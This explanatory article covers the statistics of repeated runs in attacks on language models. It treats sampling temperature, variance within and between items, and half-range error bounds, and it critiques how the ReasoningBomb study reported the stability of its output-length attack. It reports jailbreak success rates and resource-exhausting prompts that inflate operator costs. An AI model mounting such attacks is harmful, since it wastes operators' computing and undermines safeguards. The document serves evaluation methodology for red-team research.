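# Measuring how stable attack results are when a language model's output is sampled at random

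## What changes when the same attack is run again?

Most deployed language models generate replies in small pieces, which they pick partly at random. An attack on such a model is a prompt meant to produce something its operator does not want, such as forbidden content or an answer so long that it wastes the operator's computing time. Because of the randomness, the model can refuse a prompt the first time and comply with the same prompt the second time, or write 2,000 words and then 10,000. A study that sends each prompt once records only one of those outcomes, so its readers can't tell how much the results would vary.

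### How a reply comes to differ

The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token according to them. The lengthened text then becomes the input for the next step. Drawing tokens by chance in this way is stochastic decoding. The softmax formula contains one adjustable number, the temperature T:

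pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, which raises the probability of the most likely token, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the lowest score belonged to the end-of-sequence token, which a model uses to end its reply.

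| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| "so" | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| end-of-sequence | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 14.8% |

If these probabilities held at every step, the chance of a reply ending within ten tokens would be about 15% at temperature 0.5, 61% at temperature 1 and 80% at temperature 1.5. Lengths would also vary widely at any one temperature. At temperature 1, about one reply in eleven would end immediately and about one in seventeen would run past 30 tokens. Real models recompute the scores after each token, so their replies do not follow this pattern, and a higher temperature need not make them shorter. Their length still depends on the random draws, as their wording does.

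At temperature zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, so nothing is sampled, though hardware and serving software can still make outputs differ between runs. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) argues against testing only at temperature zero, because that suppresses variation users encounter under ordinary settings. Its repeated-request experiment used a temperature of 0.8, the documented default of Ollama, a program for running models locally.

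Each sampled token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a small early difference can grow. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing each token of a GPT-3.5 reply with other probable tokens and having the model finish the text many times from each replacement. For one trivia question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until token 34, where the outcomes shifted abruptly to a different, wrong name. Some of these forks, where a single token changes the likely outcome, occurred at unremarkable points, such as a punctuation mark or the choice between "that" and "who".

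GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the tasks were ordinary test questions rather than attacks. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives newer examples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. In one, the model left the birthday host out of the count when "There are 4 friends" was followed by a comma, but included the host and reached the right answer when it was followed by "invited". The researchers produced this split by altering the model's internal signals, without sampling, so it illustrates how much can depend on one token but does not show how often chance alone produces such a split.

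### Items, runs and two kinds of result

Measuring this variation requires distinguishing items from runs. An item is one fixed attack prompt. A run is one independent generation for that item under fixed settings, including the temperature, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and any length limit. Running ten items three times each produces thirty replies, but still tests only ten attack prompts.

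Each run uses a different random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws. Reusing the seed should, in principle, reproduce the reply, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. Fixing the seed also repeats just one of the model's possible replies and gives no information about the others.

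A run ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token or the reply reaches the token cap, the maximum number of tokens that the tester or operator allows. Caps differ a great deal between studies. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), a benchmark of prompts that provoke very long replies, capped replies at 5,000 tokens. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on models that reason at length, capped them at 32,768 tokens for open models and 64,000 for commercial ones.

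A low token cap can change results by itself. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 items and harmed none, because the lower cap had been cutting answers short. In another experiment, on 1,319 questions, raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 left 99.47% of answers in agreement and increased average use by only 2.9 tokens. The cap is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens a run uses, so researchers have to count the tokens generated.

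An attack result can be a quantity, like that count, or a verdict of success or failure. The verdict comes from a judge, which can be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another language model that labels the reply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) represent the judge as a function that takes the reply and the original harmful request and returns 1 or 0 (*Comparison requires valid measurement*). The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of items that the judge counts as successes. A judge that is itself a sampled language model can label the same reply differently from one run to the next, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out.

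One reply can yield both kinds of result, and the two can conflict. Feiglin's team had a language model label each reply as a refusal or not. For some kinds of prompt, several models wrote close to 5,000 tokens in replies labeled as refusals, explaining themselves or partly doing the task anyway. Those runs were failures for an attack meant to extract the content but successes for one meant to raise the bill.

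A verdict also carries less information per run than a reply length does. A single reply of 9,000 tokens gives at least a rough size, but a single success could come from an item that works every time or one that works one time in ten. Only repeated runs can distinguish the two.

### Spread between items and spread between runs

Results vary because some items are stronger than others and because each item gives different results from run to run. The token counts below are invented and cover two attacks, A and B, with three items each.

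| Attack | Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Item mean | Longest minus shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 200 |
| A | 2 | 5,900 | 6,000 | 6,100 | 6,000 | 200 |
| A | 3 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| B | 1 | 1,900 | 10,100 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 8,200 |
| B | 2 | 2,000 | 6,100 | 9,900 | 6,000 | 7,900 |
| B | 3 | 5,900 | 10,000 | 2,100 | 6,000 | 7,900 |

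Both attacks contain the same nine token counts, so they have the same average of 6,000 tokens and the same overall standard deviation of about 3,267. But in attack A, nearly all the variation comes from the choice of item, and repeating an item changes the result little. The three items in attack B are equally strong on average, and the result of any single run depends heavily on chance.

The law of total variance makes the split exact:

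total variance = variance of the item means + average variance within an item

For attack A, the item means have a standard deviation of about 3,266, and the runs within an item have one of about 82. For attack B, the figures are 0 and 3,267. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies this split to ordinary model tests and divides both parts by the number of questions to get the uncertainty of the average score. Adding items therefore reduces both parts, while adding runs of the same items reduces only the within-item part. More runs would help a great deal with attack B but hardly at all with attack A.

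Temperature affects how much of the variation is within questions and how much is between them. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, and found that most of the variation was within questions at temperature 0.8 and between questions at 0.2. The total was similar at both temperatures, so a single overall error bar would not have shown the change. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the proportions may not apply to attacks.

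An ASR of 50% can mean that half the requests always work and the other half never do, or that every request works half the time. Chouldechova and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 replies to each under each of 49 decoding settings, using two Llama 2 chat models. The single-run ASR stayed near 0.2 across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never worked began to work occasionally. Llama 2 is several generations old, so its ASR of 0.2 is not an estimate for current models, but any model's average can stay the same while the success rates of individual requests move in opposite directions.

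The size of the within-item part depends heavily on the model. Feiglin's team ran each prompt four times. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and three smaller open models, the standard deviation across the four runs was close to zero for most prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-3-8B and two Llama models, a notable fraction of prompts varied by more than 1,000 tokens, under a cap of 5,000. The comparison is loose because the open models ran at temperature 1 and the commercial ones at their providers' defaults.

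### Ranking attacks, testing defences, estimating costs

Suppose a rival attack produces 7,000 tokens on every item in every run, 1,000 more than attack B's average. A tester who sent each of B's items once would report an average of 3,267 tokens and put the rival far ahead if they got run 1, but would report 8,733 and put B first if they got run 2. There are 27 ways to pick one recorded run for each of B's three items, and B beats the rival in 10 of them. Attack A has the same average as B but never beats the rival. *The Great Pretender* gives an illustrative example of the same problem with verdicts, in which an ASR of 70% in one paper might come out at 50% or 85% in a replication through changes in seeds and judge labels alone.

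A test of a defence compares two random samples, one taken before the defence is added and one after. If an attack succeeds half the time and the defence does nothing, one run before and one run after will still show a success followed by a failure a quarter of the time. Feiglin and colleagues tested a reminder to be concise by running the same prompts with and without it, four times each. On non-attack prompts, the reminder cut GPT-5's average reply from 1,933 tokens to 1,365, with standard deviations of 1,066 and 917. With only a few single replies, it is easy to miss a fall of that size or to see one that isn't real.

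Serving cost is where output-length attacks, prompts meant to raise an operator's bill by provoking very long output, made run-to-run variation hard to ignore. Liu's team approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the cost per token. The operator knows the input length when the request arrives. The other two lengths emerge only as the model generates. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, widen the uncertainty, because the length of those steps depends on the problem and on the draws. In Liu's measurements DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, averaged 791 tokens on short factual questions and 18,136 on competition mathematics. Under a flat monthly subscription, the provider absorbs nearly all of that difference.

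The variation on a single fixed prompt can also be large. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how unstable reasoning models are, lists a run deviation in cost of 78% for Qwen3 235B Thinking, with an interval from 36% to 125%. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats a reasoning model's cost as random because the model spends hidden tokens before the visible answer. High temperatures can make the variation much larger. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) estimated how many runs per item were needed to measure the length of a model's reasoning to a chosen precision. At lower temperatures, it took between 5 and 18 runs. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B at temperature 2.0, it took far more runs than the researchers had.

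Long runs matter most to an operator because they occupy machines that other users are waiting for. Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which one request in ten was an attack. The attacks took 27.4% of the computing time with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and 64.3% with a cap of 32,768. To plan for such traffic, an operator needs to know how much the length of an attack's replies varies, as well as the average. Liu and colleagues sent every attack prompt three times and reported each average with an error bound computed from the longest and shortest of the three replies.

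## How is a relative error bound calculated from repeated runs?

Each item's half-range is half the difference in length between its longest and shortest replies across the repeated runs. Averaging the half-ranges over all items gives the absolute error bound, in tokens. Dividing that bound by the average reply length gives the relative error bound, a percentage. Liu and colleagues used this percentage to argue that ReasoningBomb, their output-length attack, gives steadier results than the prompts they compared it with.

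Suppose a test has n items and k runs of each, and xᵢⱼ is the token count of item i in run j. Then

hᵢ = (maxⱼ xᵢⱼ − minⱼ xᵢⱼ) / 2

E = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

relative error bound = E / M

where hᵢ is the half-range of item i, E is the absolute error bound and M is the mean of all n × k token counts.

With three runs, the middle reply affects M but not E. An item with replies of 9,000, 9,100 and 15,000 tokens has the same half-range as one with 9,000, 12,000 and 15,000. Liu and colleagues call their measure "sample-wise variance", which is confusing because variance usually means the average squared distance from the mean. They print the bound after a ± sign, which many papers use for a standard deviation or a confidence interval. Here the bound describes only the three sampled replies, and a fourth could fall well outside their range.

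### Three items worked through

The token counts in this example are invented.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Half-range | Half-range ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 25.0% |
| B | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 33.3% |
| C | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Average | 14,333 | 15,167 | 16,000 | 15,167 | 1,167 | 19.4% |

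Dividing the mean half-range of 1,167 tokens by the mean reply length of 15,167 tokens gives a relative error bound of 7.7%. A researcher could instead calculate the percentage for each item and then average the three, which gives 19.4% from the same nine replies.

The two figures differ because they weight the items differently. Averaging the percentages counts every item equally. Dividing one average by the other counts each item in proportion to its length, which becomes visible when the ratio is rewritten with mᵢ as the mean of item i:

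E / M = Σᵢ wᵢ × (hᵢ / mᵢ), where wᵢ = mᵢ / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

Item C produced 70.3% of all the tokens, so its 0% gets 70.3% of the weight. Item A gets 26.4%, and item B, which varies most for its length, gets only 3.3%. The weighted sum is 0.264 × 25% + 0.033 × 33.3% + 0.703 × 0%, or 7.7%. Dividing the averages gives a lower figure than averaging the percentages when longer items tend to vary less relative to their length, and a higher figure when shorter items do. If every item had the same percentage, both methods would give the same figure.

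Most of the gap here comes from item C. Without it, the two methods give 25.9% and 29.2%. A token cap would also produce three identical long replies, and C's zero would then reflect the cap rather than a steady model.

Both orders are valid. An operator estimating a token bill can reasonably divide the averages, since long replies make up most of the bill. Averaging the item percentages better suits a researcher who wants to know how repeatable a typical prompt is, though its weakness is that an item with replies of 20, 30 and 40 tokens counts as much as one with replies of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000. Readers can't compare a study's "relative variability" with another study's figure unless they know which order each used.

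### The ReasoningBomb measurement

Liu's team tested ten models. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 answer without a separate reasoning stage. The other eight are reasoning models, of which five are open (DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2, Nemotron-3 Nano, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-32B) and three are commercial (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview). The team generated 150 prompts for each of three versions of the attack, which limited prompts to 128, 256 and 512 tokens. They ran each prompt three times, using the recommended sampling settings for each open model.

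The commercial models were tested on only a tenth of any set with ten or more prompts, to avoid burdening the services. That leaves 15 prompts and 45 replies per model for each version of the attack. One comparison set, 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, shrinks to three problems, so GPT-5's result on it, 2,222 ± 319 tokens, is based on only nine replies.

One table gives the mean and absolute error bound for each model's completion tokens (all the tokens it generates, including reasoning). A second table covers reasoning tokens alone. On DeepSeek-R1, the 256-token version averaged 21,538 ± 2,542 completion tokens, a relative error bound of 11.8%. Across the ten models, the relative error bound for this version ranges from 10.5% on Qwen3-30B to 30.5% on Kimi-K2, where replies averaged only 2,688 tokens.

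The paper states that the half-ranges are averaged over prompts, but not how the models are combined. For the 256-token version, the unweighted average of the ten models' means is 18,759, which matches the table, and the same calculation for their bounds gives 2,958. Every model therefore counts equally, although the commercial ones received a tenth of the prompts. The average for reasoning tokens covers only the eight reasoning models, as Liu and colleagues note on their project page. The relative bound is calculated after averaging, and 2,958 / 18,759 gives the paper's figure of 15.8%.

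The table below shows the results of the same steps for the three versions and five of the comparison sets. LLM-Gen is a set of 150 puzzles written by a small model with its reasoning mode turned off. CatAttack, ICL and AutoDoS are earlier attacks by other researchers.

| Prompt set | Completion tokens | Relative bound | Reasoning tokens | Relative bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb, 128 | 17,096 ± 2,410 | 14.1% | 17,995 ± 2,172 | 12.1% |
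| ReasoningBomb, 256 | 18,759 ± 2,958 | 15.8% | 19,263 ± 2,716 | 14.1% |
| ReasoningBomb, 512 | 17,570 ± 2,648 | 15.1% | 17,727 ± 2,456 | 13.9% |
| LLM-Gen | 13,904 ± 2,479 | 17.8% | 13,969 ± 2,430 | 17.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 11,926 ± 2,130 | 17.9% | 12,338 ± 2,208 | 17.9% |
| CatAttack | 4,628 ± 996 | 21.5% | 4,559 ± 1,032 | 22.6% |
| ICL | 7,928 ± 2,840 | 35.8% | 8,487 ± 3,001 | 35.4% |
| AutoDoS | 11,585 ± 4,931 | 42.6% | 1,186 ± 707 | 59.6% |

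Liu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb's relative variability is 11% to 21% lower than that of the most stable baseline for completion tokens, and 19% to 31% lower for reasoning tokens. These are relative reductions, not percentage points, since subtracting 21 points from the lowest baseline figure for completion tokens, LLM-Gen's 17.8%, would give a negative number. ReasoningBomb's figures for completion tokens range from 14.1% to 15.8%, which are 21% and 11% less than 17.8%. For reasoning tokens, they range from 12.1% to 14.1%, which are 31% and 19% less than the baseline's 17.4%. In percentage points, the differences are only about 2 to 4 for completion tokens and 3 to 5 for reasoning tokens.

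The paper does not name the baseline for these ranges. Its passage on stability compares ReasoningBomb with AIME 2024 and does not give LLM-Gen's percentage. But LLM-Gen is the only baseline that fits the reasoning-token range. Against AIME 2024, that range would be 21% to 33%.

The comparison also depends on dividing by the mean. In tokens, the 256- and 512-token versions vary more from run to run than LLM-Gen does (± 2,958 and ± 2,648, against ± 2,479). Their relative error bounds are smaller because their replies are much longer, by 35% for the 256-token version.

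### Averaging over models

A study that combines several models must also choose whether to divide or average first. Liu and colleagues average the models' means and bounds and then divide, which gives the most weight to the models that write the longest replies. If we instead calculate a percentage for each model and average the percentages, the 128-, 256- and 512-token versions of ReasoningBomb have bounds of 16.7%, 17.6% and 18.1%. AIME 2024 has 19.2% and LLM-Gen 20.4%, which makes AIME 2024 the most stable baseline. ReasoningBomb still has the lowest figures, but its advantage in completion tokens falls from 11–21% to 6–13%.

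The order matters far more for one of the baselines, Engorgio, an earlier attack that mostly drew short replies from these models. Liu and colleagues call its 128-token version brittle because its average of 731 ± 734 tokens gives a relative variability of about 100%. MiniMax-M2, where the result was 4,886 ± 6,909 tokens, accounts for 94% of the combined error bound. On the other nine models, Engorgio was a weak attack but not an especially unstable one by this measure, with a relative error bound of 18.0%, about the same as LLM-Gen's.

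### The envelope around the run averages

An error bound built from half-ranges describes how much individual items vary. Readers often want something else, namely how much the overall average would move if someone repeated the whole test. A short proof connects the two. Take any run r. For every item, the result in that run is at least the item's minimum and at most its maximum:

minⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢᵣ ≤ maxⱼ xᵢⱼ

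Adding up these inequalities over all n items and dividing by n gives

L ≤ Aᵣ ≤ U

where Aᵣ is the average over all items in run r, L is the mean of the item minima and U is the mean of the item maxima. Every run's average therefore lies in the interval from L to U, the envelope. Its width, U − L, is exactly 2E, or twice the absolute error bound. The proof needs no assumption about how reply lengths are distributed, or even that the runs are independent. It covers only the runs in the data, though, and not future ones.

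In the example, the minima are 9,000, 1,000 and 32,000, with a mean of 14,000. The maxima are 15,000, 2,000 and 32,000, with a mean of 16,333. The three run averages (14,333, 15,167 and 16,000) lie between these two means and span 1,667 tokens, compared with 2,333 for the envelope.

The run averages do not reach the envelope's limits because run 1 contains the shortest reply to item A but the longest reply to item B, and these partly cancel. Reversing the order of B's replies would put both of the shortest replies in run 1 and both of the longest in run 3. The run averages would then be 14,000, 15,167 and 16,333, with the lowest and highest equal to the envelope's limits. The error bound would stay the same because it does not depend on which run a reply came from.

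Such an alignment is very unlikely in all but very small tests. If runs are independent and no replies tie, the chance that one of three runs contains the shortest reply to every one of n items is 3 × (1/3)ⁿ. That is 1 in 9 for three items and 1 in 19,683 for ten. Usually, each run mixes long replies to some items with short replies to others, which partly cancel in the average. When items vary independently and by similar amounts, the spread of the run averages shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the envelope stays about as wide as n grows. With 150 prompts, the envelope would be about 12 times as wide as the spread of the run averages. By that estimate, the ± 2,542 for the 256-token version on DeepSeek-R1 would correspond to run averages within only about 200 tokens of their midpoint. Liu and colleagues do not report each run's average, so readers cannot check this estimate from the paper.

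*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports both quantities for ordinary multiple-choice questions, using ten runs of each of five models on eight tasks at temperature zero. Its best possible accuracy counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and its worst possible accuracy counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, these are U and L. On college mathematics, Mixtral-8x7B had a best possible accuracy of 75% and a worst possible accuracy of 3%, an envelope 72 points wide. The accuracies of actual runs never differed by more than about 15 points on any task. The models are old, so neither figure is a guide to current ones, but the contrast follows from the arithmetic for any model whose answers to many questions change between runs.

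The envelope and the difference between run accuracies are easy to confuse. Atil and colleagues define them as separate measures, but in their discussion they cite Mixtral's 72 points as an example of the second.

An average score can be stable across runs even when the answers to individual questions are not. *Eureka* (2024), which evaluated large models using three runs per question, reports that the standard error of the average score is a poor indicator of instability on individual questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), each model's overall accuracy barely changed over ten repetitions, yet models with almost identical accuracy differed widely in how consistently they answered a given question.

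The envelope and the printed ± interval have the same width but can cover different ranges, because the ± interval is centered on the mean and the envelope is centered halfway between L and U. The two centers coincide in the example because the middle reply to each item is exactly halfway between the other two. They differ for an item with replies of 2,000, 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, which has a mean of 5,000 and a half-range of 4,000. The interval 5,000 ± 4,000 runs from 1,000 to 9,000, but the replies range from 2,000 to 10,000.

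Liu and colleagues use both forms. Their tables give the symmetric ±, while the bars in their chart of reasoning tokens run from the average minimum to the average maximum, so they can extend further on one side of the mean than on the other. The chart is more informative when a few runs are extremely long. For example, the table gives 4,886 ± 6,909 for Engorgio on MiniMax-M2, a range that would include replies of negative length if read literally. With three runs, a relative error bound can't exceed 150%, and it reaches 150% only when two of the replies have no tokens. Engorgio's bound here is 141%, so most of the tokens must have come from prompts that drew one very long reply and two short ones.

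A reader who has only the mean M and the ± value E can still calculate limits that must contain every run's average. With three runs, an item's longest and shortest replies each differ from its mean by at most two-thirds of the range, or four-thirds of the half-range. Averaging over all items puts every run's average within 4E/3 of M. For the 256-token version on DeepSeek-R1, these limits are 18,149 and 24,927 tokens, while the printed interval runs from 18,996 to 24,080.

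## How much can three runs show?

After three runs of a prompt, there is a 50% chance that a fourth reply will be longer or shorter than all of them. This follows from symmetry. If four runs are independent and use the same settings, each is equally likely to be the longest, so the newest is the longest with probability 1/4 and the shortest with probability 1/4. For k earlier runs, the rule is

P(next run falls outside the range) = 2 / (k + 1)

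It holds whatever the distribution of lengths, as long as no two runs tie. Ties make the probability lower.

A range does better at containing the median, the length that half of a model's possible replies to the prompt exceed. Each run has an even chance of landing above it, so the range misses the median only if all k runs land on the same side:

P(range contains the median) = 1 − 2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 1 − 2^(1−k)

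For three runs, that is 75%. Neither formula applies to the mean, which a rare but enormous reply can raise above every run in a small sample.

Another run can widen a range but never narrow it, so half-ranges grow with the number of runs. The last column below gives the expected half-range, in standard deviations, for lengths that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

| Runs | Next run outside the range | Range contains the median | Expected half-range |
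|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 40% | 87.5% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 18% | 99.8% | 1.54 |
| 16 | 12% | over 99.9% | 1.77 |

Error bounds from different run counts are therefore not directly comparable. The 256-token version of ReasoningBomb had a relative error bound of 15.8% from three runs. If its output lengths were normally distributed, ten runs of the same attack with the same prompts and models would give a bound of about 29%.

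With 150 prompts, a fourth run would fall outside the three-run range on about 75 of them. The fourth run's average over all the prompts would still almost certainly lie inside the envelope, because the envelope is far wider than the spread of the run averages.

### Occasional very long replies

Reply lengths are often far from normally distributed. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On average, the standard deviation of the reply lengths for a prompt was 1.09 times their mean, and the 99th-percentile reply was 10.8 times as long as the median. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed, meaning that very long replies are rare but not negligible.

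The explanation Zheng's team offer is that some continuations are much less likely to stop than others. A model that has opened a block of structured data, for example, will rarely end its reply before closing the block. If a continuation has a chance p of stopping at each token, it runs past t tokens with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, or roughly e^(−pt) when p is small. Suppose that the density of p across continuations is close to c × p^(α−1) near zero, where c and α are positive constants. Averaging over p then gives, for large t,

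P(length > t) ≈ c × Γ(α) / t^α

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant here because α is fixed. This probability falls much more slowly than an exponential one. If α is 2 or less, the variance would be infinite without a token cap, so a measured standard deviation would depend heavily on where the tester set the cap.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, found less variation across 16 replies per prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at temperature 0.8. For a typical prompt, reply lengths differed from the median by an average of 11.5% to 18.2%, depending on the model and task. But for six prompts picked as examples, the longest reply was 2.0 to 4.0 times the median. They recommend the median as a more stable summary of each prompt's reply length, because a few very long replies can shift the mean a lot. A cost estimate still needs the mean, since the operator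 pays for the long replies too. Both studies used ordinary prompts, and reply lengths under output-length attacks could have heavier or lighter tails.

Three runs can give a badly misleading picture of how much results vary. Suppose an item's replies are 2,000 tokens long 95% of the time and 20,000 tokens long otherwise. The mean is 2,900 tokens and the standard deviation is 3,923. In 86% of three-run tests, all the replies have 2,000 tokens, so the half-range is zero. In nearly all the rest, it is 9,000. The expected half-range is 1,283 tokens for three runs and 3,611 for ten, which is 2.8 times as large. For normally distributed data, it would be 1.8 times as large. No single factor can therefore convert half-ranges between run counts for every attack.

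In a test of 150 such items, about 21 would produce a long reply within three runs, so the half-range averaged over all items would show the instability even though most individual ranges would not.

### What other measures of spread add

The table applies several measures to item A from the earlier worked example, which had replies of 9,000, 12,000 and 15,000 tokens.

| Measure | Question it answers | Item A |
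|---|---|---|
| Half-range | How far apart were the longest and shortest of these runs? | 3,000 |
| Standard deviation | How far do runs typically lie from the item's mean? | 3,000 |
| Coefficient of variation | How large is that distance relative to the mean? | 25% |
| Average pairwise difference | How far apart are two runs on average? | 4,000 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | Where could the average of very many runs lie? | 4,548 to 19,452 |
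| 95% tolerance interval | Which limits contain at least 95% of possible replies? | Not available from three runs |

The standard deviation estimates a property of the model's output that does not depend on how many runs the tester makes. With three runs, the estimate is very rough. Even if the data were normal, a 95% confidence interval for item A's true standard deviation would extend from about 1,600 to 18,900 tokens. The range is almost as precise with three runs, estimating the spread of normal data about 99% as efficiently as the standard deviation does, but this falls to about 85% with ten runs. The range's main drawback is that it depends on the number of runs.

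The average pairwise difference avoids this problem because its expected value is the same however many runs the tester makes. With three runs, it equals exactly 4/3 of the half-range for any distribution, since the two smaller gaps between replies add up to the largest. The ±2,958 tokens for the 256-token version of ReasoningBomb therefore means that two replies to the same prompt differed by 3,944 tokens on average. A team with ten runs per prompt could calculate the same quantity and compare the results directly.

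Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which makes short and long items comparable. The relative error bound serves a similar purpose but, like the half-range, it depends on the number of runs.

A confidence interval estimates the mean, not the next reply, so it narrows with more runs, while a range widens. For three runs of normal data, its half-width is 4.30 × s / √3, where s is the sample standard deviation. Heavy tails can make the interval useless at this sample size. For the item with replies of 2,000 or 20,000 tokens, all three replies would be 2,000 tokens long in 86% of three-run tests. The interval would then have zero width and miss the true mean of 2,900. Success-or-failure verdicts need other intervals because they take only two values.

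A tolerance interval comes closest to what many readers assume a ± figure means. It contains at least a stated share of all possible replies, with a stated confidence. A distribution-free version can use the shortest and longest runs as its limits. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Tolerance Intervals (Normal Distribution)* explains that the share of the population inside such an interval follows a known beta distribution whatever the population looks like, provided it is continuous. The confidence that the range of k runs contains at least a share q of replies works out as

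confidence = 1 − k × q^(k−1) + (k − 1) × qᵏ

With three runs, there is 0.7% confidence that the range from the shortest to the longest reply covers at least 95% of the distribution. Ten runs raise this to 8.6% and 25 runs to 35.8%. SigmaZone's *nonparametric method* gives the same result for 25 runs as an example of too small a sample. Reaching 95% confidence takes 93 runs. An operator who cares only about long replies needs 59, because the longest of 59 runs exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The longest of three does so only 14% of the time.

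### More items or more runs?

Few testers can afford 93 runs of every prompt, and for estimating an attack's overall average they do not need them. Suppose a tester draws n items at random from a large population of attack prompts and runs each k times. The variance of the overall mean M then has the same two parts as the total variance:

Var(M) = σ_B² / n + σ_W² / (n × k)

where σ_B² is the between-item variance and σ_W² is the average within-item variance. The square root of Var(M) is the standard error. The two invented attacks below have between-item and within-item standard deviations of 4,000 and 3,000 tokens (attack X) and of 1,000 and 6,000 tokens (attack Y).

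| Items × runs | Total runs | Standard error, X | Standard error, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 3 | 150 | 616 | 510 |
| 50 × 6 | 300 | 592 | 374 |
| 100 × 3 | 300 | 436 | 361 |
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 289 | 351 |

For attack X, doubling the runs per item barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the items cuts it by 29%. For attack Y, doubling either one reduces the standard error by almost the same amount. With 50 items, no number of runs could bring X's standard error below 566 tokens.

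For a fixed total number of runs, one run of each of as many items as possible always gives the most precise overall mean, if new items cost nothing. But attack prompts can be expensive to produce. If preparing an item costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per item is about

k = (σ_W / σ_B) × √c

With c = 4, this gives 1.5 runs per item for attack X and 12 for attack Y. A tester who runs every item only once also cannot separate the two sources of variation. Running most items once and a random subset several times makes it possible to separate them.

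If the tester cares only about these particular prompts, the between-item part drops out, and attack X's standard error with 50 items and three runs falls from 616 tokens to 245. The smaller figure describes how much the average would change if someone reran the same prompts, while the larger one also covers a fresh set of prompts of the same kind. Treating the 150 replies as 150 independent items would give 408 tokens, which is the wrong standard error in both cases.

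Repeated runs can be more useful when the goal is to learn about individual prompts. Wang and colleagues trained predictors of reply length on a fixed total number of sampled replies. On long-document tasks with Qwen, their method had an average error of 57.83 tokens after training on three replies to each of about 1,263 prompts. The best competing method had an average error of 67.91 tokens after training on one reply to every prompt in the full set. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the repeated replies may not account for the whole improvement. On mathematics questions, their predictors did best with one reply per prompt.

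### Resampling whole items

The variance formula applies to a mean. For a ratio such as the relative error bound, it is easier to estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which simulates new tests by redrawing from the data:

1. Draw n items at random from the n tested, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn item together.
3. Recalculate the statistic from the drawn items.
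4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

Keeping each prompt's runs together matters because replies to the same prompt resemble each other. Drawing replies individually would treat three runs of one prompt as three different prompts.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage version in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They redrew the questions 10,000 times and, within each drawn question, redrew its runs. The second stage counts part of the run-to-run variation twice, because the observed item averages already contain it. With 50 items and three runs, it would raise attack Y's standard error from about 510 tokens to 648. The increase is small when most of the variation comes from differences between items.

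Redrawing runs is a worse idea for half-ranges because three draws with replacement from three different replies include both the longest and the shortest only 44% of the time, so most of the simulated ranges would be too narrow. For the relative error bound, a tester should redraw the items and keep each item's three runs unchanged. The resulting interval shows how much the three-run bound depends on the choice of prompts, but not what more runs per prompt would have produced.

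### How many runs do token counts need?

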